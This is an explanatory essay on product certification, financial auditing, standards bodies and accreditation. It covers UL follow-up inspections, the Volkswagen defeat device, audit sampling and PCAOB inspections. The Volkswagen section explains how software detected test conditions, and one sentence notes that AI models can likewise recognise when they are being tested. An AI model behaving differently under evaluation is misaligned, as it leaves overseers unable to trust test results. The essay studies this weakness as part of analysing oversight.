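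In the process UL Solutions (2024) describes for applicants, a separate project reviewer makes a final verification with the customer after testing, then sends a notice authorising certification. The laboratory also lists the product so that others can look it up. In the 1910s it sent these listings in bulletins to its branches and to subscribing insurers, and now it keeps an online directory.

The manufacturer still has to show that it can make the machine it submitted. An inspector may visit the factory for an initial production inspection, to compare the machines coming off the line with the tested one. After that, the manufacturer can put the mark on its products as long as it accepts further visits. These are unannounced, according to Tameson's *Why Is UL Certification Important?*, a guide from an industrial parts supplier.

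During the follow-up period, field engineers examine products at the factory and may also collect samples there or buy them on the open market for more testing. If they find that the company has switched to thinner insulation, the company has to correct the problem. If the discrepancy is serious, UL Solutions can stop the company from making machines with the mark or have the mark removed. Machines already in people's kitchens are harder to deal with, because withdrawing a certificate doesn't repair them.

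### From a few samples to every unit

The office manager wants to know about the machine on her counter, which the laboratory has never tested. To rely on the mark, she has to infer that the tested samples represent the design, that the factory keeps building that design, and that the test conditions resemble her office in the ways that matter. Engineers call the laboratory's part "type testing" because the laboratory tests a few units to judge a whole type of product.

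Type testing works well for faults in the design. If the plans put a live wire too close to the casing, every machine has the fault, and one sample is enough to reveal it. It works badly for faults that appear only in some units. If a share p of the machines have a loose wire, the chance that n randomly chosen samples all look sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one machine in ten is defective, a laboratory that tests three randomly chosen machines has a 73% chance of finding no defective ones. If one in a hundred is defective, it would need to test 299 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. It would need to test even more if the manufacturer chose the samples, because a careful manufacturer would be unlikely to send a machine with a loose wire.

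Regular visits to the factory help in two ways. An inspector who compares the parts with the approved list can spot a change that affects every machine. Repeated sampling also makes it more likely that somebody finds a common but irregular fault. If a fifth of the machines are defective and an inspector tests three on each visit, one visit will miss the problem 51% of the time, but four visits will all miss it only 7% of the time. (This assumes that the inspector picks machines at random and that the factory doesn't improve its work just for the visit.)

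In a 1914 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill told fire-protection experts that testing a sample was "of itself, insufficient". By then, 60% of the laboratory's work took place outside its own buildings. Its inspectors examined goods at about 1,000 factories, and for some industries they also collected products that had been in use for months or years and tested them again. They tested every section of fire hose because it was so important.

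Merrill also thought the labels protected manufacturers from each other. A company that skimped on insulation could undercut its rivals, and buyers wouldn't see the difference, so the rivals would have to skimp too. Akerlof made a similar argument about used cars more than half a century later. Follow-up visits can limit the problem only if they make skimping too risky.

### A tester paid by its readers

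Consumers Union, a non-profit founded in New York in 1936 and now called Consumer Reports, avoids taking money from manufacturers for its tests. It buys products in ordinary shops, publishes comparisons in its magazine and takes no outside advertising. Most of its income comes from readers. Like the early Lloyd's Register, it loses some income when people read borrowed copies, but unlike the Register, it can't fine the people who lend them.

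Consumers Union's readers want to know which coffee machine to buy. It can compare the coffee's taste, the pump's noise and the price, while a safety laboratory usually reports only whether a machine meets its standard. Consumers Union can also test a machine when the manufacturer objects. Because it buys machines in shops, a manufacturer can't easily supply a specially prepared sample.

Buying in shops has disadvantages too. The testers see a machine only after it has gone on sale, and they have no right to inspect the factory or demand the design documents. They can publish a warning about a dangerous machine but can't withhold a mark the maker needs. They also have to test products that enough readers care about, so a hospital looking for an industrial circuit breaker probably won't find one reviewed in the magazine. And because each test usually covers only a few units, the arithmetic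 about loose wires applies here too.

Reader surveys can partly make up for this. If thousands of owners report whether their machines broke down, Consumers Union learns about far more units than it could afford to buy. But owners can report only what they notice, so surveys help much more with experience qualities than with credence qualities. A laboratory that can take the machine apart and visit the factory is more likely to find hidden safety faults, provided it wants to find them.

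### Cars that recognised the test

Both kinds of tester usually assume that a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does elsewhere. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that behaved differently. Every car sold there needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission standards, as the California Air Resources Board explains in its notice *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars met the standards when tested. In normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software made the emission controls less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

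Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes this list from the EPA's notice to the company. A car in an emissions laboratory runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds without needing to be steered, a combination that would hardly ever occur on a real journey.

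The tests that led to the discovery of Volkswagen's emissions fraud were meant to show that diesel cars could run cleanly. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted proof for European lawmakers and expected to find it in cars sold in America. It asked for proposals in November 2012, according to a timeline in Thiruvengadam (2019), and a team at West Virginia University tested three cars in a laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013. Two were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

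The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. The team submitted its final report in May 2014, and in December Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. In September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report, its engineers finally admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device".

Factory follow-up would not have caught this, because an inspector would have found the same software in the cars on sale as in the cars that passed. Testing more cars would not have helped either. If the chance of failing the laboratory test is close to zero, 10,000 passes provide no evidence of how the cars behave on the road. Regulators already had programmes for checking cars in use, and these had found nothing wrong. The test results held for the other cars, but only under test conditions. Tests of AI models have the same weakness when the models can recognise that they are being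 tested.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to car manufacturers, telling them to expect tests beyond the standard laboratory cycles, under conditions that drivers could reasonably meet in normal use (EPA, 2015). Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported that these would include tests on the road. The letter relied on existing regulations, so the EPA already had the power to run such tests during the seven years when Volkswagen used software to deceive it.

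The EPA had a reason to keep the laboratory cycles alongside road tests. When every car follows the same pattern at the same temperature, regulators can compare the results, and manufacturers know in advance what their cars must do. On the road, hills, traffic and weather change the results, so a moderately high reading may be hard to interpret. A reading of 15 to 35 times the limit is much easier to act on. Road tests also make it harder for a manufacturer to write software that recognises the test, because it doesn't know the route or the conditions.

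## Financial audit: how investors came to rely on accountants

A laboratory can take a coffee machine apart to check it, but people who invest in the company that makes the machine get most of what they know about the company from its managers. The managers decide how to spend the investors' money and then write the accounts that show how well they spent it. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines those accounts and gives an opinion on them that anyone thinking of buying the shares can read.

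### Managers reporting on themselves

Suppose the founder of the coffee machine company owns all of it and wants a $100,000 car that the business doesn't need. If the company buys it, he bears the whole cost. If he first sells 80% of the shares but keeps running the company, the car costs him only $20,000, and the other shareholders pay the rest. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) analysed this as an agency problem, which arises when one person makes decisions on behalf of another and their interests differ.

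In a made-up example, investors expect a founder to waste or take $1 million of their money, so they pay $1 million less for the shares and he bears the loss. He therefore gains if he can convince them that he will behave well. If audits cost him $100,000 and reduce the expected loss to $300,000, he is $600,000 better off. Jensen and Meckling's "agency costs" include what the two sides spend on monitoring and on promises of good behaviour, as well as the loss that remains. In this example, audits reduce them from $1 million to $400,000.

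The founder's reason for hiring an auditor resembles the manufacturer's reason for paying for a safety mark. But the auditor also works on other people's behalf and may prefer to avoid difficult work. In *Auditing*, a survey of the subject's history, Maltby and Chandler quote the accounting scholar Peter Armstrong's objection that "monitors are agents too", so somebody would have to monitor the auditor, and so on without end. DeAngelo answered that an auditor with many clients will resist pressure from any one of them, because a damaged reputation would put the other clients' fees at risk.

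### Audits before the law required them

If audits are worth more than they cost, companies should have bought them without being told to. Watts and Zimmerman (1983) argued in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* that they did. They traced audits from medieval English merchant guilds through the early trading companies to the limited companies of the nineteenth century. They also thought the market explained why professional accountants replaced shareholders as auditors in the middle of that century, since more companies needed audits and accounting firms had grown by handling insolvencies.

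British law provides a partial test, because Parliament required audits, then stopped requiring them, then required them again. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from an official investigation of the British audit market, gives the dates. An Act of 1844 made audits compulsory for newly registered companies, in the hope of preventing fraud and mismanagement. The requirement worked badly, partly because shareholders could appoint an auditor who was neither competent nor independent. In 1856 Parliament moved the audit rules into model articles, a template constitution that companies were free to reject. Audits became compulsory again for most companies in 1900, but the law did not generally require a qualified auditor until the late 1940s.

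Nearly all companies kept the audit while they were free to drop it. Acheson, Campbell and Turner, in *Private Contracting, Law and Finance*, read the articles of 483 public companies formed between 1862 and 1899 and found that 97% provided for audited accounts. These companies were not simply copying the template, because on average they adopted only about six of the 11 shareholder protections the study tracked in it. Many companies also hired professional accountants as auditors long before they had to. Edwards and West (2021), in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*, cite an 1886 count in which 77% of the 943 listed British companies with known auditors did so.

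Earlier records fit Watts and Zimmerman's argument less well. In *Business History*, Freeman and colleagues examined 452 company constitutions from 1720 to 1844. Only 20% of the English constitutions written before 1826 provided for a regular audit, compared with 35% of those written afterwards. In Scotland the share stayed at about 20%. Many shareholders could instead check the accounts themselves. Before 1826, 53% of the English companies let shareholders inspect the books at any time, but only 32% did afterwards. Auditors may have become more useful as shareholders lost this access, though directors who wanted fewer shareholders inspecting the books also had reason to prefer an auditor.

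An audit clause also doesn't show whom the auditor served. Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux found in *Contractual Freedom and the Evolution of Corporate Control in Britain* (2014) that most companies' articles shifted power from shareholders to directors. Edwards and West identified 69 companies that paid for a "continuous audit", in which an accountant checked the books throughout the year. Directors used it largely to monitor employees. The accountants often earned £200 or £300 when the average annual wage was below £50. In 1849 a former railway chairman told a parliamentary committee that it would be better to have no audit than one by an auditor who wasn't entirely independent of the directors.

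So British companies did buy audits voluntarily, but not always for the reason Watts and Zimmerman gave. Maltby and Chandler criticise Watts and Zimmerman's history for assuming that guild members and railway shareholders wanted the same thing from an audit. The Lancashire cotton mills of the late nineteenth century show how much shareholders' use of audits could vary. When the mills had many small local shareholders, those shareholders insisted on audits and did the work themselves. Then a few financiers bought large blocks of shares. They brought in professional auditors but relied little on audits, because they could review the bank balances and authorise the spending themselves.

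### What the American laws changed

The rival view is that legislation created the modern audit. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies offering new securities to the public to provide audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required listed companies to provide audited annual accounts.

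Most of these companies already had auditors. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the surviving annual reports of 1,528 American public companies for auditors' statements. They found that fewer than 30% of companies had an audit in 1900 and about 80% did in 1933. For the New York Stock Exchange alone, Edwards and West cite older figures of 82% in 1926 and 94% by the time of the hearings on the 1934 Act. Since 1932, the exchange had been asking companies applying for a listing to commit to annual audits.

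The average share of companies that were audited was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than before, but it had been climbing for decades. Once Bourveau and colleagues allowed for this trend, the increase shrank to 4 to 6 points. They also compared companies that had to comply with companies the new rule didn't affect. The estimated effect in these comparisons was 3 to 8 points, and none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

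The companies that had to start having audits also didn't gain noticeably in market value, or in how easily investors could trade their shares, compared with companies that had already chosen audits. This comparison would not show the benefit if the law made investors trust every listed company more. Bourveau and colleagues think that unlikely, because shares traded outside the exchanges, where the rule didn't apply, followed similar trends.

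The 1933 Act probably did more to change whom auditors had to answer to. *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* (Sriram, 1997) quotes an accounting firm that wrote in 1933 that audits were not for the benefit of stockholders. The courts had largely agreed. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, where an auditor had failed to uncover a client's inflated accounts, the judges held that outsiders could sue an auditor for fraud or gross negligence, but only the client could sue for ordinary negligence. The 1933 Act removed that protection for accounts used to sell new securities.

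According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, accountants were unenthusiastic about the law, even though it guaranteed them work, because they feared penalties and government control. The government had considered using federal auditors instead, but leading accountants persuaded it that private firms had the necessary expertise and independence.

The evidence supports Watts and Zimmerman on where the demand for audits came from, since most listed companies in both countries had audits before a law required them. There is much less evidence on whether those audits were any good. Bourveau and colleagues could count auditors' statements but could not observe their work, and Sriram lists prominent critics, some of them accountants, who thought audited accounts were too unreliable to base investments on. The American laws extended audits to the small group of companies that still lacked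 them and gave investors a legal claim against careless auditors they hadn't hired.

### How an audit works

Suppose the coffee machine company made a profit of $10 million last year, and its customers owed it $10 million at year's end. Before auditing the company, an accounting firm checks that its staff have no ties to it, such as owning shares. The firm and the company then sign an engagement letter. In it, the managers accept responsibility for preparing the accounts and promise access to the records, and the firm agrees to examine the accounts against published accounting standards.

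Next, the auditor decides how large an error would matter. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, which here is $500,000. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *How Do Auditors Determine What's Material?* on the Columbia Law School blog, point out that this choice shapes the plan for the rest of the audit. A lower threshold means more testing. Smaller errors can also be material, for example if a $50,000 error turns a loss into a profit or conceals a bribe.

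The auditor then looks for places where the accounts could be wrong by that much. Cash in the bank is fairly easy to confirm. Sales are riskier if the managers' bonuses depend on them, because a manager then has a reason to record January's sales in December or invent a customer. The auditor uses this risk assessment to decide where to spend the most time.

The company has its own safeguards, which auditors call controls. Its software might not let anyone record a sale until the warehouse has entered a shipping document. To test this control, the auditor can pick some recorded sales, look for the matching documents, and perhaps try to enter a sale without one. If the control works, the auditor can examine fewer individual sales later.

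Checking every debt would cost too much, so the auditor takes a sample. One method is to treat the $10 million as ten million separate dollars, pick some of them at random, and examine the invoice each belongs to. A $100,000 invoice is then a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one, which makes sense because it could contain a much larger error.

An invoice proves little by itself, since it comes from the company whose honesty is in question. Auditors therefore also look for outside evidence by writing to customers to ask what they owe, getting balances directly from the bank, and watching the company count its stock. American auditors learned the value of this from a fraud discovered in 1938 at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose managers had invented both stock and customers. The company's auditors had examined the paperwork but had neither watched a stock count nor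 written to the customers. The profession soon made both steps standard.

Finally, the auditor asks the managers to correct any errors. If no material error remains, the auditor gives a "clean" opinion, stating that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. If the managers refuse to correct a material error, the auditor should say so in a qualified opinion, or in an adverse opinion if the error affects the accounts as a whole. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

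### How much checking is enough

Auditors plan their testing with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen and the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.

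Suppose the auditor of the coffee machine company will accept an audit risk of 5%. To be cautious, she sets inherent risk at 100%. Her tests of the controls suggest that they would miss half of all material errors, so control risk is 50%. Detection risk can then be at most

5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%.

This figure determines the size of her sample. If $500,000 of the $10 million in debts is fictitious, each randomly chosen dollar has a 95% chance of belonging to a real debt. The chance that all n dollars in a sample do is 0.95ⁿ, the same formula that gave the laboratory's chance of missing a loose wire. That chance first falls below 10% at 45 dollars. If the controls had been useless, she would have needed a detection risk of 5% and a sample of 59. Both sample sizes assume that she recognises every fictitious debt she picks, and she probably won't if she checks the debts only against forged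 invoices.

In 100 audits like this one, 50 sets of accounts would contain a material error when the auditor started testing. She would find the error in 45 of them and miss it in 5. If the companies corrected the 45, then 5 of the 100 published accounts would be wrong, which meets the 5% target. But she would have found no errors in 55 of the audits, and 5 of those 55 accounts, or about 9%, would be wrong. An auditor who has found no errors should therefore be somewhat less confident than the target suggests.

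Auditors also judge the inputs rather than measure them. If control risk is actually 70%, the same tests leave an audit risk of 7% without anyone knowing. The model covers only whether an auditor discovers a problem, not whether she reports it, yet doubts about honesty helped to ruin the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002.

### Reasonable assurance and the expectation gap

Auditors say that a clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Even an auditor with unlimited time could not give a guarantee, because some figures in the accounts are predictions, such as the cost of repairing coffee machines that will break under warranty next year. A customer who is in on a fraud can also confirm a debt that doesn't exist.

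English judges had reached a similar position by 1896, in a case about the Kingston Cotton Mill. The mill's manager had exaggerated its stock for years, and the auditors had relied on his figures. The Court of Appeal held the auditors not liable. One judge said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", meaning that he had to use reasonable care and skill and investigate anything suspicious, but could otherwise believe trusted employees.

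Many investors would have preferred auditors to search for fraud. The difference between what an audit provides and what people expect from it is called the expectation gap. A clean opinion on the coffee machine company means that its accounts follow the accounting standards and that the auditor, after reasonable work, found no material error left in them. An investor may take it to mean that the managers are honest, that the business is sound, or that the auditor would have found any fraud.

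The gap has existed for as long as the profession. Maltby and Chandler quote an 1892 auditing textbook reporting that some auditors thought they need only compare the balance sheet with the books, while others thought they should trace every transaction to its source. They also suggest that auditors had something to gain from leaving their duties unclear. Shareholders wanted auditors to find fraud, but managers would pay for business advice, and an accountant who wanted that work had reason to play down the search for fraud.

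American auditors responded to the *Ultramares* case partly by promising less. Bourveau and colleagues found that in the 1930s auditors moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. The auditors' statements also became about 49% longer, though the time they took to sign off the accounts barely changed.

The public continued to expect more of auditors, and American courts sometimes encouraged this. In *United States v. Arthur Young*, the Supreme Court called auditing a "public watchdog" function and demanded "complete fidelity to the public trust" (quoted in *The Importance of Auditing and Audit Regulation to the Capital Markets*, a speech published by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms). This was a broader duty than the English judge had described when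 he compared auditors to watchdogs.

Clearer wording can narrow the gap between what investors expect of an audit and what it provides if they expect the impossible, but it is a poor remedy if they expect something auditors could reasonably do. Before 1938, for example, an investor might well have assumed that an auditor would check whether a company's inventory existed. The profession closed that part of the gap by adding this check to the audit.

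### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a more basic criticism in the 1990s, arguing that audits can become rituals that produce comfort rather than knowledge. His main target was the "audit explosion", his term for the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and government departments. As Maltby and Chandler summarise the argument, an organisation that expects an audit has to make itself auditable, so it produces figures that an auditor can check, whether or not they measure what matters. A hospital might write a procedure for handling complaints, and an auditor might confirm that the procedure exists, without anyone learning whether patients get good care. Submitting to the audit then takes the place of being trustworthy. Power also thought that auditing was "invulnerable" to its own failures, because demand for it survives however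 badly a particular audit goes.

Power was suspicious of financial audits too. Auditors had been testing selected entries for about thirty years before their textbooks discussed scientific sampling, and he argued that they used the science to justify a practice they had adopted to save money. A late justification can still be a good one, even if Power is right about the motive. A random sample of 45 dollars has the same chance of revealing fictitious debts whatever the auditor's reason for not checking every debt. His argument is stronger against auditors who pick convenient invoices and then claim statistical support for their conclusions.

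Power's critics can reply that companies paid for audits when no one required them to, which they would hardly have done for an empty ritual. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies with voluntary audits had more easily traded shares than those without, and that companies tended to choose auditors who knew their industry and didn't depend on a few large clients. This is the strongest reply to Power on financial audits, but it isn't decisive. The companies that chose audits seem to have needed outside money more, so they may have had other reasons to make their shares easy to trade. Audits may also have attracted investors by reassuring them, even if they verified little. And the companies that adopted audits only because of the SEC gained nothing measurable, as we would expect if Power is right, although their investors may simply have had little need of an audit.

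More direct evidence survives from English estates in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, where auditors questioned the local official aloud, compared his harvest with the yield they expected, and struck out expenses they didn't believe. He then owed the difference. The accounts show what he claimed, what the auditors refused and often why. Government audit goes back at least to the royal treasury of the 1170s, and Maltby and Chandler use this long history to question Power's picture of auditing as a recent import from business. The estate accounts also show that an audit can uncover problems and make someone pay for them, whereas the steamboat inspectors who collected $5 for a perfunctory look at a boiler did neither.

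Investors have trouble telling which kind of audit they are getting, because an auditor's successes are mostly private. In the example of 100 audits, the 45 companies that corrected their accounts would publish the same clean opinion as the companies whose accounts were right from the start. At most, the public would hear about the five missed errors.

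## Standards bodies and accreditation: who sets the criteria and who checks the checkers

If someone inspected auditors, investors could more easily tell the careful ones from the careless ones. But an inspector needs written criteria for careful work, as does anyone comparing attesters.

One laboratory might pass a coffee machine if less than 0.5 milliamps of current reaches the casing when the machine is cold. Another might allow 0.7 milliamps but measure after an hour of brewing, when more current usually escapes (both limits are invented). An office manager couldn't tell which laboratory's mark is harder to earn. If both laboratories used the same limit and method, a pass from either would mean the same thing, apart from differences in how carefully they work. Accounting standards similarly let investors compare the profits of companies that would otherwise count their sales differently.

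### How a committee writes a standard

ISO, the international standards organisation, has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Members join its committees either as participants, who must vote, or as observers. Its committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, writes the standards for laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies. CASCO's remit also includes promoting mutual recognition between countries' systems, according to iTeh's summary, *ISO/CASCO*.

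A standard starts as a proposal. If enough of the committee's members want it, a working group of experts writes a draft. The members send in comments, often about single words, and the group has to answer them. The national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on a revised draft, and many of them ask the public for comments first. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After publication, the committee must consider at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

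ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as no important group continuing to oppose a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. This gives a stubborn minority a lot of influence. One way to satisfy it is to replace a number in the standard with a word such as "appropriate", but then each laboratory has to decide what is appropriate, which makes their certificates harder to compare.

Many experts on ISO committees work for companies that will have to follow the standard, because ISO doesn't pay the experts and their employers do. A new limit on current could cost a coffee machine manufacturer millions but make a difference of only a few cents to each buyer, so the manufacturer sends an engineer and the buyers don't send anyone. The engineer probably knows more than anyone else on the committee about how coffee machines fail, but he also knows which limit his employer's machines can meet.

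The American National Standards Institute requires a balance of interests on standards committees, which for safety standards has usually meant that no group holds more than a third of the seats. A balanced committee doesn't always prevent one interest from deciding the outcome. In 1980, members of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the main American electrical code, were about to vote on a proposal to let builders run wires through plastic pipes. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

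Standards are also slow to write and revise. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years to write, and a committee may then leave it alone for much longer. The 2020 vocabulary of conformity assessment replaced one from 2004 and added entries for "impartiality", "independence" and "verification" (ISO, 2020, foreword). The delay probably did little harm in that case, but a laboratory that tests a new kind of product may have to invent its own criteria in the meantime, or use old ones that ignore the product's main dangers. Committees can avoid some of this by writing rules for organisations instead of products, as in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI systems. Such rules go out of date more slowly, but a certificate based on them provides less information about any particular product.

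### Accrediting the laboratory

A coffee machine has to meet a product safety standard, and the laboratory that tests it has to meet ISO/IEC 17025. CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, has written similar standards for product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and for the accreditation bodies that check laboratories and certifiers (ISO/IEC 17011). According to a draft of another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17067, people in the field call the series the "CASCO Toolbox". The draft covers schemes, which are sets of rules for what attesters should check, against which requirements and by which method. Consumer organisations and attesters can run a scheme, and the rules needn't be in writing.

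An accreditation body sends assessors to the laboratory to read its procedures, ask when its instruments were last calibrated, and watch the staff carry out a test. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their results. If thirty laboratories measure about 0.5 milliamps and one measures 0.8, that one probably has a faulty meter or a bad method. Proficiency tests are valuable because they examine results. Much of the rest of an assessment examines procedures, so it is more open to Power's objection that an organisation can make itself auditable without being any good.

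A British laboratory with customers in forty countries could face forty such assessments. To avoid this, accreditation bodies agreed to accept each other's decisions, and until the end of 2025 two international organisations ran the agreements. According to *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*, a page from IAAC, the accreditation group for the Americas, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, while the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered bodies that certify products, people and management systems.

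On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced ILAC and IAF and launched its own recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Most relying parties probably didn't notice the change. Singapore's accreditation council, SAC, assured its customers that their accreditations and the old ILAC and IAF marks would remain valid during the transition.

*Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This is still largely an aim. An American employer, for example, still needs equipment with the mark of a laboratory that OSHA has recognised, whatever accreditation a foreign laboratory holds.

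An accreditation body joins the arrangement through peer evaluation. Assessors from other accreditation bodies visit it, watch it assess a laboratory, and check its work against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise many of these visits, and IAAC's *International Recognition* explains that these groups also need recognition from the global body.

### Where the checking stops

A laboratory tests the coffee machine, an accreditation body checks the laboratory, a regional group checks the accreditation body, and a global body checks the regional group, but nobody accredits the global body. Peter Armstrong saw the same regress in auditing, where every monitor needs a monitor.

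An endless chain would be cheaper than it sounds. Suppose that every check costs $20,000 and that each checker oversees 100 others at the level below. Accrediting the laboratory then adds $200 to the cost of each product test, checking the accreditation body adds $2, and the next check adds 2 cents. Even an infinite chain would add only

20,000 × (1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³ + …) = 20,000/99 ≈ $202.

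The bigger difficulty is that an extra checker helps only if she is competent and has a reason to be honest. If her only reason is fear of the next checker, the same problem recurs one level up. Checkers at higher levels also see less of the coffee machine, since a global evaluator may be reading reports about assessors who watched a laboratory. Real systems therefore end the chain with something other than another check.

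Many chains of checkers end at a government. The European Union requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, which has public authority and may not compete for customers. A government can force an attester to open its files and can ban it from the market, but how well it uses these powers depends on politics.

Accreditation bodies check one another through peer review. They understand each other's work, and each has something to lose if a sloppy member devalues everyone's certificates. But a body that is strict with another this year may be assessed by that body a few years later, which may discourage strictness.

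Liability and reputation replace the last checker with a penalty for failure, but both work only if somebody discovers the failure, which is difficult with credence goods.

The remaining option is to publish enough evidence for outsiders to catch a false attestation themselves. No final checker is then needed, because anyone can check. This works only if outsiders can judge the evidence once they see it, and often they can't.

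### Inspecting the auditors

American auditors relied on peer review until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes the change. Under peer review, audit firms paid other audit firms to review them, and critics doubted that the reviewers were independent. Even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years. The PCAOB gets most of its money from listed companies, answers to the SEC and can penalise auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years.

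PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the team. They also examine the firm's quality control. They might think the auditor of the coffee machine company never established whether the customers' $10 million debt was real. The firm can respond, but if its answer doesn't satisfy them, the public report lists a deficiency without naming the company. A "Part I.A" deficiency means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The firm then has to do the missing work and improve its later audits. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then.

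A deficiency in an audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit industry's own association, reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. Most accounts are sound, so an auditor can usually skip a check without missing an error. Inspectors also favour risky audits, so the deficiency rate in their sample may be higher than the rate across all of a firm's audits.

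### What the inspections changed

Gipper and colleagues looked for an effect in share prices, which should move more in response to surprisingly high or low profits if investors trust the figures. They measured each surprise as the gap between earnings per share and the median analyst forecast, and compared it with the share's unusual price movement over the three days around the announcement. Economists call the strength of this relationship the earnings response coefficient.

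The PCAOB inspected American auditors first, so foreign companies listed in the United States could serve as a comparison group. After inspections began, the share-price response to a given earnings surprise rose by almost 20% for American companies relative to that group. A surprise that used to move a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%.

The law that created the PCAOB also brought in other reforms, which might explain the increase. But Gipper and colleagues found an even stronger effect among companies exempt from the law's requirement for audits of internal controls. They also found an increase among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years, which let them compare American companies with each other. This is fairly good evidence that inspections made investors trust accounts more, though it doesn't establish that the accounts deserved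 more trust or that the benefits exceeded the costs. Gipper and Leuz had worked for the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser, though it didn't fund the study.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined auditors' opinions on companies' controls for 2010 to 2013. An auditor who finds a material weakness in the controls must issue an adverse opinion. Audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised a larger share of their work on controls. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% when the rate of criticism was at the 10th percentile and 5.2% when it was at the 90th.

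Companies whose accounts really were misstated became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, and issuing more adverse opinions didn't earn an audit firm better inspection reports later. This suggests that the firms hadn't just become harsher to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose, as they would if auditors were doing more work. The published version of the study, Defond and Lennox (2017), reports the same pattern. This evidence is a stronger reply to Power than the history of voluntary audits, because it concerns problems that auditors found and reported.

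Some foreign governments don't allow the PCAOB to inspect their auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in controls and warned more often that a client might fail, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspection programme existed.

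Inspections work less well when auditors know which audits the inspectors will choose. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of audit firms' reviews of their own work, found that teams often put extra effort into audits their firm later inspected. After a good rating, their effort fell back to its old level.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, cheated more directly. Its staff used stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect to alter past audit work, and the firm agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC's order found that this had substantially improved KPMG's inspection results for 2016. As with Volkswagen's cars, the good results revealed little about performance outside the test. KPMG staff obtained the list of planned inspections again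 in 2017, but colleagues reported them before they could change the audit papers.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The four largest firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Their combined rate of Part I.A deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5%. The two next-largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, as Flook reported in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

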